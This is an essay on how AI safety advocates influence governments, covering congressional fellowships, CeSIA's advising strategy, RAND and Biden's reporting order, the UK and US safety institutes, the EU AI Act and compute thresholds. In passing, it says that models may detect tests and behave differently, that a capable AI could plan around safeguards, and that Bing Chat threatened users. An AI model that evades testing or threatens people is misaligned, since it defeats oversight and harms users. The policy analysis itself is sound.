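Lazzaro attributes the whole arrangement to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. That is right for the executive branch, but congressional offices have their own rules.

The Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and approved non-profit organisations. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the federal personnel office (OPM), limits these assignments to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, as negotiated with the lender. Borrowed staff keep the right to return to their old jobs. Federal conflict-of-interest law bars them from taking part in matters in which their home organisation has a financial interest. OPM also tells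 agencies not to offer them permanent posts, because the Act is not meant for changing careers.

Ben Buchanan, for example, was directing a research project at CSET when Matheny, by then at the White House, brought him in to work on AI policy. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Georgetown University kept paying his salary and benefits and that the federal government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, although Open Philanthropy had funded the centre where he became known. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He later helped design controls on the export of advanced chips to China.

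In Congress, an outside sponsor may pay a fellow if the programme mainly benefits the fellow's education. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual 2022 Edition* (2022) adds that the arrangement must not give special interests an undue advantage, and that members should not assign fellows to work that benefits the sponsor. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for the programme that supplies them.

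The House and Senate differ most in what they disclose about outside-paid staff. Senate offices must report these staff when they arrive, every quarter and when they leave, according to guidance from the Senate Ethics Committee (2021). POGO found that the House required no such reports. Even in the Senate, only 30% of the 230 placements from 2008 to 2018 in one large science fellowship's directory had both required forms on file. Those figures predate the AI fellowships, and POGO has not published a comparable count for Horizon.

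### Three ways to run a meeting

Most advisers never hold a government post, so they have to earn officials' attention. Charbel, the CeSIA co-founder who defended invisible work in 2026, described three stances an adviser can take.

Charbel calls the first approach the bazooka. The adviser delivers a prepared message regardless of what the official is working on. Charbel began this way himself, and says that technically trained newcomers often do because they believe there is little time left. The approach makes sense if the adviser may get only one meeting, but if the message fails to interest the official, there may not be a second.

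The second stance is that of a useful assistant. The adviser asks what the official is working on that month and helps with it, even if the subject has little to do with catastrophic risk. This might be a short note on a question that puzzles the official, or an introduction to someone worth knowing. Charbel's memos often point out that another official document already uses a certain phrase, so the official can use it without political risk. This makes a measure safer to support, which may matter more to a nervous official than another argument for it.

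After weeks or months, the official may call with a question closer to the adviser's real concern. By then the adviser has reached the third stance, trusted adviser, and can speak more frankly.

The weakness of this approach is that an adviser may never find the moment to speak frankly. Charbel accepts that an adviser who never explains the real risks becomes a sycophant. A critic replied that the danger was greater than he allowed, because trusted advisers have a reason not to raise anything new or disturbing and so may slow the policy they were supposed to advance. The critic recommended explaining openly what one believes and why, so that trust rests on being right rather than on providing political cover.

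Charbel also says that the senior officials he works with in continental Europe do not take Twitter seriously as a source. CeSIA studied its own LinkedIn posts and found that most of the likes came from people already in the AI safety community. Only its direct messages there had reached policymakers. A public profile still helped it recruit staff and look credible.

### Why France differs from Britain

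The right stance depends partly on how many people can make the decision. ControlAI can risk a bad meeting with one British MP because there are hundreds of others. In an executive branch where only three or four connected people matter, a single bad meeting could damage a large share of a group's access.

France concentrates power over AI in the executive. Voters elect the president directly, and the president appoints a prime minister who need not sit in parliament. Much of the relevant legislation has already passed at EU level, as the AI Act. Most of the decisions left to France are for the executive, such as what position to take in negotiations. Charbel therefore thinks CeSIA's time is better spent persuading two or three advisers than a whole parliament.

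British prime ministers come from Parliament and depend on its support. Backbench MPs can embarrass a government into acting, and an MP briefed today may be a minister next year. This gives ControlAI's method a better chance in Britain than it would have in France.

Charbel probably understates the French parliament's influence. It brought down governments in December 2024 and September 2025, so a president without a majority cannot ignore it. But those disputes were about budgets, and AI has never come close to deciding a confidence vote. Charbel is also not certain of his own conclusion. If he had three times the staff, he would put a third of them on a campaign like ControlAI's, because French MPs can sign open letters, ask questions in committee and make it politically safer for ministers to act.

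His strongest argument for working with executives applies beyond France. There is no world parliament, so governments negotiate through ministers and officials in the G7, the OECD and the UN. Executives also enforce laws. The effect of the EU's AI Act will depend on the European Commission's AI Office and on whether a commissioner is willing to fine companies during a geopolitical crisis. The Act also excludes military uses, which only executive decisions can govern.

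Access to the executive can disappear after an election, though, when the adviser who granted it leaves. Support spread across a legislature takes longer to build but is more likely to survive a change of government. An organisation like CeSIA could lose most of its influence at once if it lost two contacts.

### Two questions in the Hiroshima framework

CeSIA's work on the Hiroshima AI Process, the voluntary questionnaire for AI companies, shows how helping officials with an official text can be a way to seek influence. People who help revise the questionnaire are doing work that officials already want done, so they don't have to persuade a government to start something new.

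Charbel says CeSIA used that opening to add its questions on whistleblowers and risk thresholds. Both subjects were respectable enough for the OECD to accept, but nobody had yet added them to the list.

A question can have an effect in stages, even though it creates no duty to behave well. A company first has to decide whether to answer, and journalists and rival firms can see if its answer is evasive. If the company gives a threshold, outsiders can compare its later conduct with it. Officials elsewhere can then cite the question as accepted international language, which makes a similar clause in a national rule easier to defend. Each stage depends on somebody reading the answers, and a company that finds the questions awkward can stop taking part.

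Charbel pursues such modest measures because he thinks many imperfect safeguards can add up. Suppose three safeguards each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if the same cause defeats all three, they fail together one time in ten, and the second and third add nothing. A very capable AI system that could recognise tests and plan around them might be such a cause. Charbel concedes that technical safeguards could fail together in this way. He expects legal and political ones, such as audits and liability rules, to fail for more varied reasons, but offers no measurements. Campaigners who think a single cause could defeat every layer have less reason to spend months on a questionnaire.

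### Closed forums and unofficial dialogues

Private meetings can put lawmakers in contact with many interested parties at once. Between September and December 2023, Schumer and his three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums, closed to the public and the press, where senators heard from invited company heads, researchers, union leaders and campaigners. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman all attended the first. Lazzaro reports that critics objected to senators relying largely on executives who stood to profit from AI, and doubted the executives' professed support for regulation.

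With so many speakers, nobody at such a meeting can explain much. Guests probably gain more from the contacts they make, because a senator's staff learn whom to call when they begin drafting legislation. The senators who ran the forums with Schumer were the ones with Open Philanthropy-funded fellows in their offices. Those fellows were well placed to suggest guests and questions, though Lazzaro does not establish that any did.

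Unofficial dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists work more slowly. Diplomats call them track two, and call official talks between governments track one. Participants speak for themselves, so they can explore positions their governments have not adopted. The best-known series in this field, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, first met in England in October 2023 and then in Beijing in March 2024. Its participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The Beijing meeting produced a joint statement of red lines, one of which was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

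Such a statement is not binding, but it can affect policy if the scientists, some of whom advise their governments, use the shared wording at home. Charbel later started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and CeSIA has worked on UNESCO's draft on the same subject. The timing is consistent with the Beijing wording having spread, but "red lines" is an old diplomatic phrase that others could easily have chosen independently.

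Side events at summits are cheaper to arrange because the officials are already in town. In February 2025, for example, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, days before governments met in the same city for the AI Action Summit. Diplomats usually negotiate most of a summit's declaration in advance, so an event that week comes too late to change much of the text and is more useful for meeting the people who will draft the next one. Even good relationships with those people have limited effect when a powerful government objects. Charbel says the US position was the ultimate obstacle in several international forums over the preceding 18 months, and that much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait if the US refuses to engage through the end of 2028.

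## What has insider work achieved, and did it last?

Insiders helped create a US reporting requirement for frontier models, government testing institutes in Britain and the United States, and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. The reporting requirement did not outlast Biden's presidency. Both institutes have survived a change of government, though with new names and narrower aims, and the EU rules remain law. The evidence of insider influence is strongest for the reporting requirement, because some of its supporters had publicly asked for it before the president acted.

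### RAND and the reporting rules of 2023

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and the results of their red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the model reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological.

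Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, so it did not need a vote in Congress.

Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had suggested the same legal route six months earlier. His April testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), proposed using the Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models. It gave 10²⁷ "bit operations" as an example of a large training run. In June, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023) put the figure at 10²⁶ operations, the number that later appeared in the order. In September his colleague Jeff Alstott, a former White House official, made six requests to another Senate subcommittee, and these went further than the order did.

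| What Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, asked for | What section 4 of the order contained |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips must report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Owners report clusters above a higher threshold; Commerce proposes identity checks on foreign customers |
| Frontier developers must protect their models from theft | Developers report what protection they use |
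| Independent assessors examine frontier models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report the results of their own tests |
| Companies and agencies get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing equivalent |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must check their customers | Officials write standards for customer screening |
| Providers must screen synthetic DNA above a set length for dangerous sequences | Officials encourage screening, and researchers with federal funding must buy from providers that do it |

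Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that the order captured all six recommendations. The order covered roughly the same subjects as the recommendations but did not adopt the same measures. It mostly required reporting where the recommendations had required action, and it left out independent assessment, the most demanding request. Its threshold for clusters, 10²⁰ operations a second, was also lenient. The leading chips of 2023 could each perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision then usual for training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold, ten times Alstott's figure.

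Cruz was hostile to the order, which he presented as part of a plan to censor Americans, but the accounts differ mainly on how much RAND helped. According to Cruz, Matheny said days before the signing that RAND had helped draft the order. Politico reported that RAND staff supplied substantial written drafts, especially for section 4, while a RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Together with the matching threshold and legal basis, these accounts make it very likely that RAND influenced the text.

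They are weaker evidence that RAND caused the White House to act. The White House had already asked the public for views on national AI priorities in May 2023. *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (2023), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, recommended risk assessments and evaluations around the release of frontier models. The White House would probably still have issued an order on AI without RAND, perhaps with different reporting rules. The funding doesn't settle the question either, because Good Ventures dates Open Philanthropy's larger gift to RAND to October 2023, after all three testimonies.

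Agencies carried out much of the order. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that they had completed every action due in the first year on schedule, more than a hundred in all. Many of these actions were reports, guidelines or plans, so the count doesn't measure any reduction in risk. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports from developers, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

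Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. In April 2024, two RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn the order and advised Congress to consider something more permanent. *Aram Gavoor on the Trump Administration's AI Pivot* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2025) presented the repeal as part of a turn towards "relentless innovation".

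Some of the order's ideas outlasted the duties it imposed. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that Biden's officials used another computing threshold in their later export rule on chips and model weights, though Trump's officials abandoned that rule too. California put the order's 10²⁶ computing threshold into a state law in 2025. In May of that year, Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework for screening synthetic DNA, which preserved the policy of screening.

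### The UK institute and the Bletchley summit

British AI safety advocates wanted the government to examine frontier models itself instead of relying on the companies' accounts. In 2021, Jess Whittlestone, now at the London think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had proposed that governments build the capacity to measure and monitor AI systems.

Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce in April 2023. In June the government appointed a chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just published an essay in the Financial Times urging the world to slow the race to "God-like AI". Hogarth hired researchers from universities and AI companies, and in September the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. By then Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and announced an international summit.

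The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from frontier AI but created no legal duties. Several leading companies made a voluntary commitment to let governments test models before release. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the governments commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by Yoshua Bengio.

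The appointments are the clearest evidence of insider influence, because they let people who had called for this kind of work direct it and decide which dangers to test for. But Sunak had funded the taskforce before he appointed Hogarth, and he also wanted Britain to lead the world in AI. ChatGPT's success and a series of public warnings from scientists had made AI risk prominent that spring. Insiders therefore probably deserve more credit for the institute's design than for the decision to create it.

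The invitations also caused a dispute. On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak, coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data. They called the summit a missed opportunity. They said the event was closed, dominated by large technology companies and too focused on remote dangers, and that the government had shut out the workers and communities AI was already affecting.

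The government's list of participants partly supports this charge. It included RAND, GovAI and Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, but no trade union. It did include some civil society groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study AI's present harms. Keeping the summit small doesn't explain why a funder of AI safety work needed a place more than a union did, though a small summit may make it easier for rival governments to agree.

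The protest did not change the Bletchley agenda or guest list. Planning the next year for a summit in Paris gave more room to jobs and AI in the public interest, as the signatories had wanted, but the French hosts had their own reasons for broadening the programme. The summits continued, but the broader programme pushed aside safety, their original purpose. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, contrasts Bletchley's "AI Safety Summit" with the "AI Action Summit" of February 2025, where the US vice president said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

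The institute fared better. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 general election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It still evaluates frontier models but depends on companies' cooperation for early access. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and ControlAI's supporters in Parliament were still asking for such rules in 2026.

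### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use. A system that sorted job applications would have faced stricter rules than a spam filter. The draft had no rules for models that could do many things, because they did not fit this scheme. Later that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked the EU to cover general-purpose systems.

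National governments were already discussing general-purpose AI models in their drafts before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Few voters had heard of these models then, so the timing supports the insiders' claim to have influenced the agenda. But it doesn't show which insiders mattered, because academics and digital rights groups also wanted the gap in the rules closed, and officials could see the gap for themselves.

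After ChatGPT's release, the subject was no longer obscure. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on developers of foundation models. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties with codes of conduct, while European AI start-ups were lobbying for lighter rules. Cédric O, a former digital minister, advised one of these start-ups, the French company Mistral. In December negotiators compromised by keeping binding duties but reserving the strictest for the most powerful models.

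Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and red-team them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. A Code of Practice describes the duties in more detail. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

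Transformer credits safety advocates inside the regulatory bodies with the Act's requirements for red-teaming and transparency. This is plausible, but so many governments and legislators worked on the Act, over so many drafts, that nobody can trace those requirements to the advocates as confidently as they can match RAND's threshold to Biden's order.

The Act survived the June 2024 European elections, which moved the Parliament to the right, and the arrival of a new Commission. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and under its timetable the Commission could fine the models' developers from August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

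In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but it left the main duties on general-purpose models in place. The Parliament and the national governments had to agree even to a delay, whereas Trump could end Biden's reporting rules with only his signature.

### The American machinery of 2025 and 2026

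The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it in NIST, the federal standards agency. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before release. No law specifically protected the institute, and Trump's return to office seemed likely to end it.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He criticised earlier regulation and told CAISI to concentrate on national security risks and foreign AI systems. CAISI remained the companies' main government contact for voluntary testing. NIST has also continued to develop ways to test models. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports on a programme that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas.

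A year later CAISI lost the leading role in Trump's order on frontier models. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) had the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models' hacking abilities are dangerous enough for them to count as "covered". Officials only had to consult NIST, through the commerce secretary. The voluntary 30-day preview applied only to these models and came before their release to selected "trusted partners". The order expressly ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

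Private lobbying is unusually visible in the case of this order. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing the next afternoon (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, all spoke with the president between that evening and the next morning (Axios, *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Trump then postponed the signing, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

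He signed a revised order twelve days later. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable changes. The revised order cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. The rest was almost the same. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) also found the final text nearly identical to a leaked draft.

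The calls very probably caused the delay, given their timing and Trump's explanation. They may also have caused the shorter access period, but the industry was already arguing about that. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to the vice president, concluded that Sacks had prevailed on timing but lost on the order itself. Safety advocates can't take full credit for the order, because Trump's officials had their own concerns about AI and hacking. It was also only a partial victory for them, because the final arrangement was entirely voluntary.

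Officials finished the testing framework by 3 August, soon after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had visited the White House the previous week to discuss the tests, and that officials had invited Anthropic to a meeting about them. The public had less opportunity to comment. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

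Secrecy makes sense for test questions that could help hackers, but it also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends using independent assessors from federally funded research centres and publishing the criteria for trusted partners. Alstott had asked for independent assessment three years earlier.

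After meeting the heads of the largest AI companies in September, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The charter started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI.

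The Force is also planning a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Its leaders said they would not tolerate late notification. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, and that Trump had called the September accord "morally binding". Reporting to the government thus returned to the agenda 21 months after Trump revoked Biden's version, this time without a legal duty to report. Recent incidents explain its return at least as well as the persistence of the people who first proposed it.

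### Do insider gains depend on who holds office?

Insiders can move fast when the executive can act alone. Biden signed his executive order on AI six months after Matheny first testified, and Britain founded a permanent institute about seven months after announcing a taskforce. But the EU's rules took more than four years from the first draft of the Act to the date they applied.

The second half of the claim fits Biden's reporting duty, but not the two institutes. A new government inherits an institute's staff, equipment and contacts with companies, and can use them for its own purposes. Whittlestone recommends safety policies of this kind, which also serve other political goals, and notes that the capacity to monitor AI can appeal to a government interested in innovation or national security. Both institutes shifted their emphasis in that direction.

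They were also easier to keep because they imposed few burdens. Neither can compel a company to hand over a model or stop a release. In both countries, insider work has therefore produced lasting gains in the government's ability to understand frontier AI, but much smaller gains in its ability to control it. The EU Act is the exception. It allows the Commission to require a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, and it has lasted because it is legislation.

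Insiders can lose their gains, or make new ones, without a change of government. Within a single term, Trump went from repealing Biden's order to asking for early access to models, and a few conversations delayed even that voluntary request. These four cases are prominent successes, so they can't show how often insider work succeeds.

| Case | Text | Adoption | Survival to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
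| Biden's reporting rules | RAND very likely influenced the threshold and legal basis; the order left out its request for independent assessment | October 2023, by executive order | Revoked in January 2025; the 10²⁶ threshold survives in California law |
| UK institute and Bletchley | Safety advocates helped to design the institute; the declaration was not binding | November 2023, by government decision | The institute survives with a security focus; later summits moved away from safety |
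| EU rules for general-purpose models | Advocates probably helped to add testing and transparency duties | 2024, by legislation | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 under the Act's timetable |
| US machinery of 2025 and 2026 | Early access fell from 90 days to 30 after industry objections | June 2025 (CAISI), June 2026 (order) and October 2026 (Force), by executive action | All three remain; testing is voluntary and the Force has yet to finish its work |

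## Why should technical experts have a special say?

Laws on frontier AI involve technical decisions, such as which models to cover and which tests to require, that few legislators can check for themselves. Experts can usually predict the effects of these decisions better than other people. They have no such advantage in deciding how much danger the public should accept, and they disagree about how much danger there is.

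### Staff, speed and access

Legislatures have few technical staff. Hardly anyone in the US House of Representatives works only on AI, as Irwin found, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Lawmakers still receive plenty of technical advice, but much of it comes from companies that their laws would regulate. Independent experts give lawmakers a way to check that advice.

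The technology also changes faster than the law. The EU took more than four years to bring in its rules for general-purpose models. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). At that rate, it grows 256- to 625-fold in four years. Nobody can write detailed rules for models that far ahead, but technical experts can identify which parts of a law will become outdated fastest, so that legislators can let officials update those parts without a new vote.

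Only people with access to the models can judge some of their risks. Testers checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon must be able to recognize dangerous help, and they can't publish everything they find. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Few legislators could write such a test or judge how much real danger a high score implies. Even a reassuring result needs interpretation, because models can often detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

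Company staff have both the knowledge and access to the models, whereas a university virologist may have only the knowledge. The argument from access therefore supports letting independent specialists examine the models, but not taking the companies' word for the results.

### One number in a law

A training-compute threshold applies a law only to models whose training took more than a set number of calculations, or operations. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and the one in Biden's order was 10²⁶. That one-digit difference affects which models are covered. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) puts GPT-4 at about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations and Google's Gemini 1.5 at 5.0 × 10²⁵, so the EU's threshold covers both models and the American one covered neither. The figures for the models are estimates, since most companies don't disclose how much computing they use.

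Kumar and Manning counted the publicly available models above each line in April 2025 and forecast the totals for the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (EU) | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ operations (Biden's order) | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

A regulator that hired enough staff to supervise 30 models would have more than 150 to supervise by 2028, many of them far behind the leading models. The number the EU regulates may differ, because some developers won't offer their models in Europe and officials can change the threshold.

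An ageing threshold can also miss dangerous models while it burdens ordinary ones, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. If the amount needed fell by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. That is below both thresholds, although the model would be just as capable. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, or have a model do more computing when it answers a question. Neither method necessarily pushes the training total over a threshold.

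One alternative is to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest yet trained. The median forecast is that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a model would no longer be covered once somebody had trained one ten times larger, which takes about a year and a half at recent rates, though it would be no less dangerous. Experts can work out these consequences, but choosing between a longer list of regulated companies and a greater chance of missing a dangerous model is a political decision.

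Experts also make drafting mistakes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds as often measured in operations per second, which is a speed, but the EU and US thresholds for models count total operations. A law that repeated this mistake and set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations per second would cover nobody, because that is a million times the speed at which Biden's order required owners to report a computing cluster.

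### How California consulted its experts

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. He asked three people to advise on a better approach: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group sent a draft to expert reviewers, published it in March 2025 and invited comments through an online form.

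More than 60 submissions arrived, at least a quarter each from academics, businesses and civil society groups. The final report, published on 17 June, summarised the criticisms and listed the changes to each chapter. For example, the group had strengthened its case against relying on compute alone and added a discussion of whether forced disclosure violates the right to free speech. This met IAP2's definition of consultation, because the group explained what the comments had changed. But the report did not attribute the comments, so readers can't tell from it whose views prevailed.

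The group described its approach as "trust but verify". It recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices and testing, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models in good faith. It also proposed a system for reporting harmful incidents, starting with a narrow list so that serious cases would not get lost among trivial ones. The group took no position on any bill, but California's SB 53, which became law that September, drew on several of these ideas.

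The group concluded that compute thresholds work best as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, while test results come only after training and user numbers only after release. The group preferred to use a model's measured risks and its effects on the public to decide who needs closer scrutiny, but it acknowledged that there was no agreement yet on which tests to trust. It also warned against letting companies decide whether a rule applies to them. New York had tried this in an earlier AI law, and many companies concluded that they were exempt.

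Several commenters doubted that California's government had enough technical expertise to regulate AI. The group listed this objection among the topics outside its scope. It had also excluded AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centres, because it understood Newsom's request to be about frontier models.

### How much evidence should a law require?

Newsom's veto message called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Five days earlier, seventeen researchers, including Li, had made a similar demand in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal" policies should rest on strong evidence of the risks, because a law written without understanding the danger may do more harm than good. They also objected that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds in Europe and the United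 States.

They still wanted governments to act, through more research on marginal risk (the danger a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines), more transparency, monitoring of harms and a "blueprint" matching possible events to policy responses. Transformer compared the blueprint to the "if-then commitments" that some AI safety researchers had already proposed, in which a company promises certain precautions if its model reaches a certain capability. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on such a plan.

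Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that demanding evidence before acting can prevent governments from getting it. AI companies hold much of the evidence, so a legislature that waits for proof may depend on the industry to supply it. In February 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers learned little from the incident.

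Companies also employ and fund many of the researchers who produce the evidence. Casper and colleagues compare this with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which paid for research that cast doubt on the harm they caused and then called for more study. They add that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the original article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and Li had co-founded the start-up World Labs. The seventeen soon added a general note about unlisted affiliations and named the companies in a later version. These ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

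In the most useful part of their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, for example by barring them from releasing a certain model. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but they think it strengthens the case for process rules, which produce the missing information. They list fifteen such measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government AI institute.

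They are too optimistic in calling the harm from a badly placed threshold "practically negligible" for a rule of this kind because the worst result is unnecessary paperwork. Officials have to read the paperwork, and the California report cites an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyberattacks will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years. The working group still expected the benefits to be far larger. A rule that requires unnecessary paperwork is also much easier to correct than an unnecessary ban.

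The two sides had moved closer by June 2025. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which accepts forecasts and historical comparisons as evidence. It notes that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great damage. The report's proposals on disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reporting are also on Casper's list. It is harder to decide how much evidence a government needs before it stops a company from releasing a model. All three frontier AI bills in Congress would give the government that power.

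### Issue advocates and honest brokers

The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes experts who advise a government as issue advocates from those who act as honest brokers. An issue advocate tries to narrow the government's choices, often to a single option, while an honest broker tries to clarify or widen them. Pielke compares an honest broker to a travel website, which shows people the available flights without telling them where to go. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*, the broker leaves the choice to the decision-maker's "own preferences and values".

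ControlAI is an issue advocate, since it asks lawmakers to back a prohibition on superintelligence. The California group was closer to an honest broker. It described four ways to set a threshold, based on the company, the cost of the model, its abilities or its effects, and explained when each would be suitable. But it also narrowed the choices by arguing against some of them and for more transparency. Tran and colleagues apply the same two roles to the evidence that commenters cite in US consultations on AI.

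Pielke regards open advocacy as a normal part of democracy, but he worries about the stealth advocate, who presents a political preference as though it followed from the science alone. Pielke (2007) argues in *Making sense of science in policy and politics* that this damages science as well as policy, because people begin to treat scientific claims as political ones. An AI researcher who tells a minister that "the science requires" a pause, or that it rules out regulation, is acting as a stealth advocate. Scientists can estimate the consequences of either choice, but the minister must also decide which matter most.

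An individual can rarely act as an honest broker on a contested subject, since everybody has biases and few people know all the relevant facts. Pielke therefore recommends committees with good links to policymakers, though a committee's balance still depends on who appoints it and what they ask. Declaring interests is useful but does not ensure balance either. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an article from 4S, a scholarly society that studies science, criticises the belief that policy follows directly from science, because it turns political disputes into endless arguments about whether opponents are real scientists. Part of the quarrel over the seventeen researchers' company ties became an argument of this kind.

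### Disagreement among experts

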